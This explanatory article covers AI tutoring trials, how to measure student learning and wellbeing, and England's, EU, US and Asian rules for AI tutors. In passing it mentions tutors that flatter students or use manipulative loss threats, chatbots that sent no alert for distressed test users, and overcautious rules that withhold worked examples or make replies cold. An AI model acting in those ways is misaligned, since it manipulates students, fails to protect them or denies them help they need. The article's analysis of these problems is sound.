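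A change that stops a tutor giving away answers may frustrate students who want them. The vendor could easily check this in the same experiment by counting how many students leave within a minute of a refusal and how many come back the next day. These counts would be ambiguous, since a student may leave because she has understood, but a large difference between two versions of the tutor would be a reason to ask students why.

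*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring what matters because it used real learners. Over two months in the summer of 2026, it compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning gains within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. That margin is wide for tutoring, where a gain of 0.15 standard deviations can be important. The accompanying leaderboard ranks AI tutors by the quality of their teaching, so a high rank is not itself evidence that students learned more.

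### What trials with students have measured

Trials involve real students, so they could in principle detect an unhappy one. Five recent trials cover a wide range of settings. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank programme for teaching English in Nigeria. The other three are school trials published in 2026. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested a tutor called Medly in science classes in England. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, taught programming in Taipei. *One Click Away* covers Khanmigo in Tennessee.

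| Trial | Students | Length | Learning result (standard deviations) | Evidence on students' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, physics | 194 undergraduates | 2 weeks | More learned in less time than in an active class | Students' own ratings of engagement and motivation |
| Nigeria, English | 1,328 at the start, 759 at the final test | 6 weeks | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English | None among the reported outcomes |
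| England, science | 929 at the start, 644 at the final test | 4 weeks | 0.33 | None from pupils; a survey of teachers came back from 6 of 39 class trials |
| Taipei, programming | 1,047 at the start, 770 in the results | 5 months | 0.15 | Motivation at the start (93% answered); later, time and attempts from software records |
| Tennessee, mathematics | 18 middle schools | 2 school years | 0.06 to 0.08 per term | Use of the tutor, from software records |

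The effects are not directly comparable, because the comparison groups did different things. In Nigeria they had no extra lessons, in England they revised on their own, and in Taipei they used the same AI tutor with the problems in a different order.

The Harvard students learned more with the AI tutor than in an active class, and they also felt more engaged and motivated. It is encouraging that both learning and feelings improved, because they had moved in opposite directions in the earlier Harvard experiment with lectures. According to the American broadcaster KQED, the tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class.

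A two-week test can show how students feel about a lesson, but not how they would feel after a year of such lessons. A tutor may be fun while it is new and become tedious months later. Students who work with an AI also miss the company of classmates, which a rating of how motivating the lesson was would not capture. Contractor and Reyes likewise measured how much undergraduates enjoyed a single assignment with AI.

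In Nigeria, 15-year-olds in nine schools could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school. They worked in pairs on shared computers, using Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied an opening prompt and kept them on task. The students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on their regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material, not just the programme's topics. Because the comparison group got no extra lessons, the result combines the effects of the AI, the teachers' supervision and up to 18 hours of extra study. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the whole gain, since human tutoring has little effect in large groups.

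The programme also took up to three hours of the students' free time each week. De Simone and colleagues suggest that later studies should check whether the programme draws effort away from school, but the only outcomes in their own study were test scores. They estimate that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on attendance. The estimate assumes that every session helps as much as the one before, and therefore that students do not tire of them.

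### Longer work in Taipei

A measure of feelings would have been especially useful in the Taipei study. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, and the researchers varied only the order of the practice problems. One group worked from easy to hard. For the other group, software used each student's attempts and conversations to estimate what she knew at the start, how good she could become and how fast she was learning, but not how she felt. It then simulated many sequences of problems and chose the next problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance.

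The adaptive group did better in a written exam without devices. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, the extra time accounted for almost all of the gain. Students chose how long to work, so the analysis can't prove that the time caused the gain.

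Chung and colleagues describe the extra time as engagement. They may well be right, since a language model also rated the adaptive group's conversations as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers. But the adaptive group got harder problems on average, and students had to solve each one before moving on. Students also had a strong reason to persist, since the course led to a government-endorsed certificate they could use in college applications. Some may have been absorbed in the work while others were stuck and miserable, and their records of time and attempts would look the same. A few questions each month about how students felt while practising could have shown the difference.

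### Students who leave and students who barely use the tutor

The students whose experience matters most may be missing from the final results. In Nigeria, 64% of the students offered the programme took the final test, compared with 50% of those not offered it. In England, the figures were 72% and 67%. Two groups that lose different shares of their students may no longer be similar by the final test.

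De Simone and colleagues checked how much this could matter by removing roughly a fifth of the test-takers from the programme group, enough to make the share of students tested equal in both groups. Removing the highest scorers gave a pessimistic estimate, and removing the lowest scorers gave an optimistic one. The effect on learning was positive in both cases. The researchers could have run a similar check for wellbeing if they had measured it. The comparison group lost more students in both countries, which is some evidence that the tutors didn't drive students away.

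Other students stay in a trial but hardly use the tutor. *One Click Away* reports that 96% of students in a Tennessee trial tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutor in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. The economist Philip Oreopoulos, who ran the Tennessee trial with Nina Low, told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

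Low use makes a finding of no harm hard to interpret. If students who were offered a tutor but rarely used it were as happy at the end of a trial as students without one, the trial would show that offering the tutor was harmless, but not that using it for an hour a week would be. Low use may itself be a sign that students dislike the tutor, but they may also be bored or prefer to ask a friend, and software records do not show the reason.

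### What the literature as a whole measures

In October 2026 Adak and colleagues published a synthesis of research on conversational tutors built on language models. They classified 88 studies by the strongest evidence each gives about learners.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| How well one component or reply works | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| What happens later in a task or conversation | 17 |
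| Learning gains in real students | 9 |
| Performance on new material, or after a delay | 1 |

Only ten of the 88 studies therefore measured learning in real students, and just one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others had different aims, such as working out how to simulate a student, and may be excellent without measuring learning. But even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured it.

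Adak and colleagues conclude that students can learn from these tutors, but that the results depend on how the tutors teach, how students engage with them and when researchers test the learning. They also cite a tutor that engaged students more than reading a text did but produced no significant short-term gain in learning.

Adak and colleagues' classification has no level for wellbeing, so a study that tracked students' mood for a year would be classified the same as one that did not. They do mention safety and students' autonomy as topics for future research. Few of the tutors were equipped to respond to students' feelings. Only 20 of the 88 studies involved an explicit estimate of the student's state, a category that includes knowledge, goals and emotions, and 14 used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next.

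### A trial that could detect a conflict

A group of schools that wants to know whether an AI tutor should withhold worked solutions could randomly assign students to a strict version that never shows one, a gentler version that offers one after several failed attempts, or ordinary homework without AI. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of that rule, much as the Taipei trial isolated the effect of the order of problems. The third group shows whether either version is better than no tutor. In the Nigerian trial, some students in the comparison group got into the sessions, and others may have learned from friends who attended. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would reduce this problem, but the schools would then need more students.

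All the students would take an unaided test at the end of the term and another about six months later, with some problems of a kind they had not practised. Success during practice is a poor substitute for these tests. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more students got three correct answers in a row when the software required it, but the requirement alone did not improve their results on a later test. When the same exercises included AI help, there were signs of a lasting gain, mostly on the material students had practised.

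The trial would also need a validated wellbeing scale, a set of questions that researchers have shown to measure wellbeing and to give consistent results. One option is the World Health Organization's WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt, for example, cheerful or calm, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Students would answer before the trial, every month during it and again at the later test. Scores on a general scale also change with friendships, illness and the weather, so the schools should add questions about anxiety over mathematics and how students feel on evenings when they have homework. Someone other than the class teacher should collect the answers and follow up students who do not reply. Only 27 pupils answered the survey in the LearnLM and Eedi trial, and the unhappiest students may be the least willing to fill one in.

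Detecting a small change takes many students. With individual random assignment and the usual statistical standards, the number needed in each group is roughly

16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting a learning gain of 0.15 takes about 710 students per group, and detecting a fall in wellbeing of 0.1 takes about 1,600. If 30% drop out, as in England, about 2,300 students per group have to start. A smaller trial could show that the strict tutor improves learning and then report no significant change in wellbeing merely because it had too few students to find one.

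Average scores can also hide serious harm to a few students. If scores on the WHO-5 wellbeing index fell by 30 points for 5% of students and did not change for the rest, the average would fall by only 1.5 points. Researchers should also report the share of students in each group whose scores fell sharply.

Leaving out students who quit could hide even more harm. Suppose 100 students start with a wellbeing score of 60. With the strict tutor, 30 of them fall to 40 and quit, while the other 70 rise to 62. If the researchers survey only those who finish, wellbeing seems to have risen by 2 points, although the average across all 100 students has fallen by 4.6. The researchers therefore need to record who stops using the tutor, when and why, and keep giving these students the tests and questionnaires.

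The schools should set limits on harm before the trial begins. A student whose answers suggest serious distress should see a trained adult straight away, even if this affects the data. An independent committee could pause the trial if, for example, the share of students with a large fall in wellbeing were five percentage points higher in the strict group than in the gentle one. Choosing such a threshold is a matter of judgement, but people can judge more honestly before they know which version improves test scores.

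The final analysis needs a limit too. The researchers could decide in advance to call the strict tutor acceptable only if they can rule out a fall in wellbeing of more than 0.1 standard deviations compared with the gentle one. Suppose they find a fall of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.05. By their rule, the question is still open, because the interval includes falls larger than 0.1. A vendor might still present the result as proof that the tutor is harmless, because the difference is not statistically significant.

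The later measurements would help to show what kind of conflict, if any, the schools face. If the strict group does better on the delayed test and its wellbeing recovered after dipping during the term, the conflict was probably between students' short-term and long-term interests. If the strict group still knows more but is also still less happy six months later, there may be a real conflict of values, and the schools would have to decide whether the extra learning justified the unhappiness.

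A trial like this would last about a year, and the tutor might change several times before the results came out. Harrison and colleagues call this a "moving intervention". They propose repeating short randomised trials, such as their own four-week trial, as the software changes. Four weeks is too short to show lasting learning or a slow decline in wellbeing. But Harrison and colleagues point out that a tutor's approach to teaching tends to change more slowly than the model behind it. A long trial could therefore test a rule that is likely to survive several updates, such as when to offer a worked solution. Vendors could then test each major new version in a four-week trial that includes a few of the long trial's wellbeing questions, and hold back any version that made students clearly unhappier.

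## How schools and governments set the rules

A vendor that finds a new version of its AI tutor makes students unhappy can hold it back, but may lose money. Governments and schools can make some of these decisions instead of vendors. England has unusually detailed rules on how an AI tutor should behave, though they aren't law. The European Union and the United States have binding laws, but these deal mainly with data, safety and important decisions about students, and contain little about how a tutor should teach.

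### What England's standards require

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards cover AI products for schools and colleges in England. An update on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The company that supplies an AI tutor to schools is responsible for meeting the standards, even if another company made the tutor's underlying model.

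The department does not rank the values at stake, but each rule gives up some of one to protect another.

| Subject | What the tutor should do | What the rule puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | Start with hints or part-steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Learning, ahead of the student's choice |
| Personal language | Avoid "I", and avoid names or characters that suggest a person | Relationships with people, ahead of comfort from software |
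| Time limits | End the session at a limit the student can't bypass | Life outside the lesson, ahead of more practice |
| Distress | Look for warning signs, direct the student to human help and alert the school where appropriate | Safety, ahead of privacy |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, guilt, threats of loss and all but low-stakes rewards | The student's own judgement, ahead of engagement |

The rule on answers also covers complete worked examples. Before explaining, the tutor should ask the student to try a first step or describe what she understands. Switching to a mode that gives fuller answers should take extra effort or a teacher's approval. The tutor should report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking and how often it complies. Signs of this include pasting text into an answer box and accepting an automatic completion of more than a few words. The rule is the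 same for a nine-year-old and a college student, although the case for overriding a student weakens with age.

The rule on personal language lets a tutor pretend to be a person only for a short exercise with a clear teaching purpose, such as playing a waiter in a French lesson. The screen must set the exercise apart from the rest of the conversation. The tutor should also remind students that AI can't replace human relationships, for example by suggesting that they ask a classmate.

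The department requires time limits but does not set a number of minutes. When time runs out, the tutor should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. A tutor also shouldn't change how it responds when a student tries to leave, and it shouldn't keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. The rule about questions might not have helped the pupils in the Eedi trial who had finished a problem and wanted to go, because LearnLM's extra questions had a purpose, which was to check for lucky guesses.

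The section on manipulation would probably rule out the late-night warning that Ruth is about to lose her 60-day streak, because it threatens a loss to make her practise. It would also rule out prizes such as AirPods. Rewards should be transparent and low-stakes, like a completion badge, and unrelated to social status or benefits outside the lesson. The section lists telling a student "That's a brilliant idea" as an example of flattery. Under the same section, vendors should not mix advertising with teaching.

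The department says that before a school switches the tutor on, the school should enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead in case a student is in distress. The supplier should also confirm those details and publish a protocol for mental health crises before the tutor is switched on.

### Where the rules pull against each other

The ban on giving worked examples by default fits badly with the evidence that beginners often need them. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, but students who already know a method gain least from seeing it worked through. A tutor could still use productive failure, in which students attempt a problem before getting an explanation. John Sweller's research would suggest starting beginners on a new topic with a finished example, which the tutor normally could not do.

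The standards don't define a "genuine" attempt. If "I don't know how to start" counts, a beginner can see an example within a minute, but if the tutor requires a line of algebra, she may have to make one up. A clearer rule would let the teacher switch on complete examples for a new topic, as long as the student then has to solve a similar problem alone.

The rules on feelings create a different problem, because a tutor should not invite students to disclose anything personal but should detect distress. It can do both if it only reacts to what a student volunteers. When Daniel, the lonely 14-year-old, writes that nobody at school talks to him, the tutor can notice that and point him to an adult. The two rules conflict when a message is ambiguous. The wellbeing chatbot Alongside asks a student whether it has understood correctly and how serious the danger is, but a tutor that asked Daniel the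 same questions would be eliciting a personal disclosure. If it doesn't ask, the safeguarding lead will receive more false alarms. The department could resolve this by allowing a short clarifying question once a warning sign has appeared.

It could also clarify how a tutor should reply. The standards call for supportive but "non-validating" language. A vendor might sensibly take this to mean that the tutor shouldn't agree with Daniel that he is stupid. A more cautious vendor might also stop the tutor from telling him that starting at a new school is hard, which would make its reply sound as cold as the talking toy's reminder about its guidelines.

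A third difficulty concerns records. Suppliers should store only the minimum data they need for monitoring and safeguarding, but the monitoring they have to do is extensive. It includes:

- recording what students type and how the tutor replies
- reporting each student's level of personal and emotional engagement, without directly disclosing what was written
- measuring how long each student uses the product
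- notifying the safeguarding lead of repeated disclosures or signs of emotional dependence

A tutor can't recognise a repeated disclosure without some record of the earlier ones, so the minimum record it needs could be almost everything Daniel has typed. Even a report with no quotations, such as "Daniel: high emotional engagement", reveals something he may have wanted to keep from his teachers. Suppliers could reduce the intrusion by keeping safeguarding records separate from the records teachers see and deleting ordinary conversations after a few weeks. The standards restrict who may see the data and what it may be used for, but set no deletion date.

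Time limits can also conflict with safety. The department lists repeated refusal to end a session as a sign of distress. If Daniel keeps typing at ten at night until he reaches the hard limit, the tutor locks until a teacher resets it, and no teacher is available at that hour. A sensible supplier would leave a helpline number on the locked screen and send any alert before the session ends.

### What force the standards have

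The standards are guidance, so the department can't fine a vendor for ignoring them, and a parent can't sue just because a tutor calls itself "I". Some of them overlap with binding law, including data protection law and the Equality Act. The Online Safety Act applies to AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites. A school can also make the standards binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract.

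The original version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), described the outcomes a product should achieve and left suppliers to decide how to achieve them. The 2026 version is much more specific. A school can check within minutes whether a tutor says "I", but would need months to find out whether pupils were becoming emotionally dependent on it. However, a specific rule can require the wrong thing even when its aim is right, as the evidence on worked examples suggests, and a supplier may follow the rule without achieving that aim.

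Pupils influenced the changes. The government-backed consultation *GenAI in Education: Have Your Say* asked them how schools should use AI, and some proposed a "schools mode" for chatbots. Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, traces the rule against giving full answers to that idea. This suggests that adults didn't simply impose the rule on children, although pupils who take part in a consultation may be keener on learning than those doing homework late in the evening. The pupils also wanted a say in whether particular tools were ready for use, which the standards don't give them. Suppliers must test products with children but decide for themselves what to do with the results.

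The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* gave another reason for the update, citing well-known cases that had raised the possibility of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

### From guidance to certification

In the same month, the government announced plans for AI tutoring tools that could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. The department therefore sets the standards for AI tutors and also wants schools to use them. In June, Kenney (2026) reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that the professional body for human tutors feared the tools would lack human oversight and wanted ministers to consult tutors before the launch. The Eedi trial gives this concern about oversight some support, because its teachers often changed LearnLM's messages, though it didn't test whether the changes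 improved learning.

Campaigners had tried to get binding rules through Parliament. The government rejected amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have set standards for classroom technology, and promised only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI, according to the 5Rights Foundation.

In October, Kenney (2026) reported in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* that ministers planned to certify products so that schools could choose safe ones. The consultation opened on 10 November. Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the Department for Education would run the scheme itself, and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The proposals cover AI tutors, software for pupils with special educational needs and the systems that hold school records. Suppliers would have to design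 their products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

A voluntary certification scheme tends to attract the companies that expect to pass. It could still pressure the others if schools refused to buy uncertified products, and the threat of legislation gives companies another reason to join.

The certificate would cover safety, so a certified tutor might still teach badly. A separate government-funded pilot looked at evidence of educational impact. It found that many companies made claims about their products and that most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*). A head teacher who sees a government certificate could easily assume someone has checked whether the product works. Printing "not assessed for effect on learning"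 on the certificate would help prevent this mistake.

On 17 November the education minister Paul Waugh said AI chatbots should not be used in schools, in answer to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots", according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). A ban on every chatbot would contradict the department's tutoring plans and its standards, which cover chatbots and personal tutors, but a ban only on general chatbots such as ChatGPT would be compatible with both. In either case, the minister's answer does not change the standards.

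### What audits have found

The best evidence on whether companies follow rules in British schools concerns data protection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited 28 education technology companies in 2024 and 2025 and published the results in *Edtech examined* in June 2026. The audits covered many kinds of product, including classroom apps, learning platforms and software for tracking behaviour.

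The most important finding was that many companies misunderstood their legal position. A company that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions is a processor. One that decides for itself why and how to use the data is a controller, and has more duties. According to Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, an analysis from the law firm Burges Salmon, most of the companies thought they were processors, but almost 70% were controllers for at least some of their work. Some were using children's data to develop products or train AI, and one had sold anonymised profiles of pupils to researchers.

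| Problem | Share of the 28 companies |
|---|---|
| Privacy information too vague to explain how the product used data | About 80% |
| Could not show how they had built children's privacy into product decisions | Nearly 80% |
| Unclear or unjustifiably long storage of data | About 70% |
| Collected unnecessary data or could not justify what they collected | Almost 50% |
| No assessment of data protection risks at all | Over 40% |

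Security was generally good, so the main danger was what the companies themselves did with the data. The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 per company, and the companies accepted 98% of them. It kept working with the 12 companies whose risks it considered highest.

The ICO did not name the companies it audited. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, says in Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* that schools therefore can't tell which products had been breaking the law. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to open their records, but it left schools with little information to act on. The British Educational Suppliers Association, which represents the industry, noted that the ICO had found good practice and had audited only a small number of companies. The government estimates that up to 1,200 ed tech businesses operate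 in England.

These audits checked compliance with data protection law and began before the 2026 standards existed, so they can't show how many tutors give away answers or lack time limits. Davies suspects that many tools would fail the new standards, partly because suppliers build them on models trained to please users and answer quickly. The audit results are still a reason not to rely on a supplier's assurances. Over 40% of companies had not carried out a risk assessment that has been part of the law since 2018, and companies are unlikely to comply better with voluntary rules on emotional dependence.

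The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that existing checks rely on documents and do not test how products behave in real conditions. As a result, it argues, "safety and accountability are assumed, but not demonstrated". The same objection applies to the certification scheme, because a supplier could submit an excellent crisis protocol for a tutor that never sends an alert, and only someone posing as a distressed pupil would discover the failure. Common Sense Media's testers did this with ChatGPT for Teens, and most of their accounts produced no alert to parents.

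### Tutors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties according to a system's purpose. In education, its high-risk category includes systems that decide admissions, assess what level of education a student should receive, monitor tests for cheating, or evaluate learning outcomes, including when those evaluations steer the student's learning. A tutor that tests a student, estimates what she knows and picks her next exercises therefore looks high-risk, while a chatbot that explains a topic when she asks and keeps no assessment of her probably isn't.

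A supplier can seek an exemption by arguing that its product poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them. An adaptive tutor works by evaluating its student, so it would be hard to exempt.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. Schools must assign competent people to that oversight. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's bans already apply, including the one on inferring students' emotions. They also prohibit manipulative techniques and the exploitation of children's vulnerability where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

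The gaps in the EU's and England's rules are almost opposite. The AI Act will carry large fines, but a tutor could comply with it while giving Ruth every answer. It could also call itself her best friend, provided she knew it was software and it did her no significant harm. England's standards cover both behaviours but carry no fines. Under the Act's test, a tutor that adapts to its student also faces more duties than one that treats every student alike. This makes sense if the main danger is an unfair assessment, but less sense if the danger is students handing over their homework, because the simplest chatbot is best suited to doing it for them.

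### American privacy and chatbot laws

American federal law protects students' data but does not regulate how software teaches them. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 gives parents the right to see their child's school records and limits whom the school may share them with. A school can share records with a tutoring company without asking parents if the company does work the school would otherwise do itself, handles the records under the school's direct control, and uses them only for that work. Families can't sue under this law. The government's harshest penalty is to withdraw a school's federal funding, which is so severe that it is hard to use for an ordinary breach.

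The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, lets schools consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the information only for education. Teachers then don't have to collect a consent form from every parent, but parents may not know which tutor their child is using.

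States have started to regulate what chatbots say. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The California law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A tutor that only teaches algebra probably falls outside the definition, while one that remembers Ruth's friends and asks about her day might fall within it. American vendors therefore have a legal reason to keep tutors impersonal, although no law requires it. A three-hour interval is also far too long to keep a tutor from taking up her evening.

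### South Korea's retreat and Singapore's slower start

South Korea's government tried to put AI into the official curriculum through digital textbooks that adapted exercises to each pupil and showed teachers how the class was doing. Schools began using them in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computer science. The education ministry had planned to make them compulsory, but after protests from parents and teachers it let schools choose for the first year, and only about a third adopted them. Parents worried about screen time, and teachers complained of technical faults, extra work and too little time to prepare.

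In August 2025 parliament reclassified the software from an official textbook to supplementary material, so it lost its guaranteed funding. The number of schools using it fell by about half the following term. Publishers had invested heavily because they expected a compulsory national market.

The retreat is weak evidence about how well the software taught, because the software lasted one term as an official textbook and a new government had since come to power. It is better evidence of the problems caused by moving quickly. A trial in a few hundred schools would have exposed the faults before anyone built a national programme around the product, and parents might have trusted the results more than the ministry's promises.

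Singapore takes a more gradual approach, keeping learning "print-first" for younger children and introducing AI as they grow older, according to The Straits Times' *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026). Teachers may withhold AI where they think pupils need to struggle. The education ministry's Learning Assistant works only when a teacher activates it, and the teacher can cap the number of exchanges. This leaves more of the decision to teachers than England's standards do, since a teacher can allow ten questions for one exercise and none for the next.

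In *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reader replied that these safeguards describe intentions, not outcomes. The education minister had told parliament in February that the ministry had no local data on whether AI use erodes pupils' cognitive abilities and was studying its effect on learning. The objection applies equally to England. The department expects suppliers to publish plans for measuring their products' impact on children's development, but those plans don't show what the impact is.

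### How a school chooses and controls a tutor

A school in England that is considering an AI tutor for mathematics homework should first decide what the tutor is for, because that determines what evidence to ask for. If the aim is better algebra, the school could ask for results on tests taken without the tutor's help and find out what the comparison group was doing. A chart of minutes spent on the platform doesn't show whether students' algebra improved.

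The next step is to assess the risks to pupils' data before any pupil logs in. The ICO's Michael Murray told Schools Week that schools should think about data protection from the start and agree on an internal procedure for vetting products. Staff can consult the Department for Education's *Data protection in schools* (2023), last updated on 25 November 2026. The contract should specify what data the supplier collects, whether it may use them to develop products, and when it will delete them. DIGIT reports that most of the companies the ICO audited applied the same storage period to every school, so schools may have little room to negotiate.

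The school could then spend an afternoon testing the tutor, after warning its safeguarding lead. A teacher posing as an invented pupil would ask for the answer without trying the problem, insist that a wrong answer is right, say that nobody would miss her, and keep going past the time limit. Then she would check the tutor's replies and whether the alert arrived. This would catch only obvious failures, and the school would have to repeat it after a major update. But it costs almost nothing and tests how the product behaves, which reading the supplier's paperwork can't do.

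Someone must also decide who can change the settings. If every teacher can lift the time limit, a keen department may keep pupils working late. If only an administrator can, a pupil who needs ten more minutes before a test will not get them. Requiring teachers to record a reason for each override is a reasonable compromise, because the school can review the reasons each term. If teachers keep lifting the limit for the same reason, the limit is probably wrong.

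Schools in England usually process pupils' data because they need it to carry out their public duty to teach. They do not rely on consent, so parents have less power to refuse than they may expect. Consent must be freely given, and a parent is not free to refuse if her only alternative is to take her child out of the lesson. However, a supplier that wants to train its model on Ruth's written work needs a parent's permission under the standards, because Ruth owns the copyright and is under 18. A school can give families a more meaningful choice by offering the same homework on paper.

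Finally, Ruth and her father need to know whom to tell if something goes wrong. The department expects every supplier to have a formal complaints procedure that resolves safety problems quickly. A complaint that the tutor keeps making her cry is harder to classify, since nothing has malfunctioned. The school can deal with that better than the supplier, because it can change the settings or let her stop using the tutor. It should also keep count of such complaints, since other pupils may have the same problem.

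Few schools have the staff to do all this for every product, and Persson told Schools Week that many lack the capacity for even the basic checks. This is a strong argument for certification, which lets one expert assessment serve thousands of schools. American districts can already use a certificate for responsibly designed AI from the non-profit Digital Promise. It developed the certificate with 39 people, including district leaders, school staff and AI researchers (Digital Promise's *A new certification to empower informed AI product procurement* (2025)).

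### The case against heavier rules

Stricter rules cost suppliers money to follow, and much of the cost is the same for a small supplier as for a large one. If certification cost £50,000 (an invented figure), the expense would be negligible for Google but would take a tenth of the annual turnover of a £500,000 company. Some small suppliers would leave the market, perhaps including those with the best ideas about teaching. A sliding scale of fees would help, though it would not reduce the staff time needed to collect evidence.

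Rules can also delay improvements. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at recognising a student's correct work. If a supplier had to wait six months for approval to change models, its pupils would be left with the worse one until then. The standards already require suppliers to test new versions before release. A certification scheme could accept those tests for routine updates and require a full reassessment only for changes in how the tutor treats pupils.

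The most serious objection to strict rules is that they may drive pupils to chatbots the rules don't cover, as school blocks on AI already seem to do in the United States. If Ruth's school tutor asks for a genuine attempt, reports her to her teacher for pasting text and locks after 40 minutes, she may do her homework with an ordinary chatbot on her phone. That chatbot would give her the answer straight away, and the school would not find out if she were in distress, so a rule that improves the school's tutor could leave her worse off.

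This is a good argument against rules that make a tutor irritating without much benefit, but a much weaker one against protecting pupils' data or banning manipulation. Few pupils would leave a tutor because it didn't flatter them or sell their profiles. Schools also have a special responsibility for the software they choose because, as the ICO points out, children often have little choice about using it. Ruth, by contrast, can delete an app on her own phone.

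The rules on withholding answers and locking sessions are the most likely to drive pupils away, and they rest on uncertain evidence about how long and how hard pupils should struggle. The department has said it may change the standards on cognitive development as research comes in. It could start by comparing classes with and without the default ban on worked examples, and asking pupils in both what else they used for their homework.
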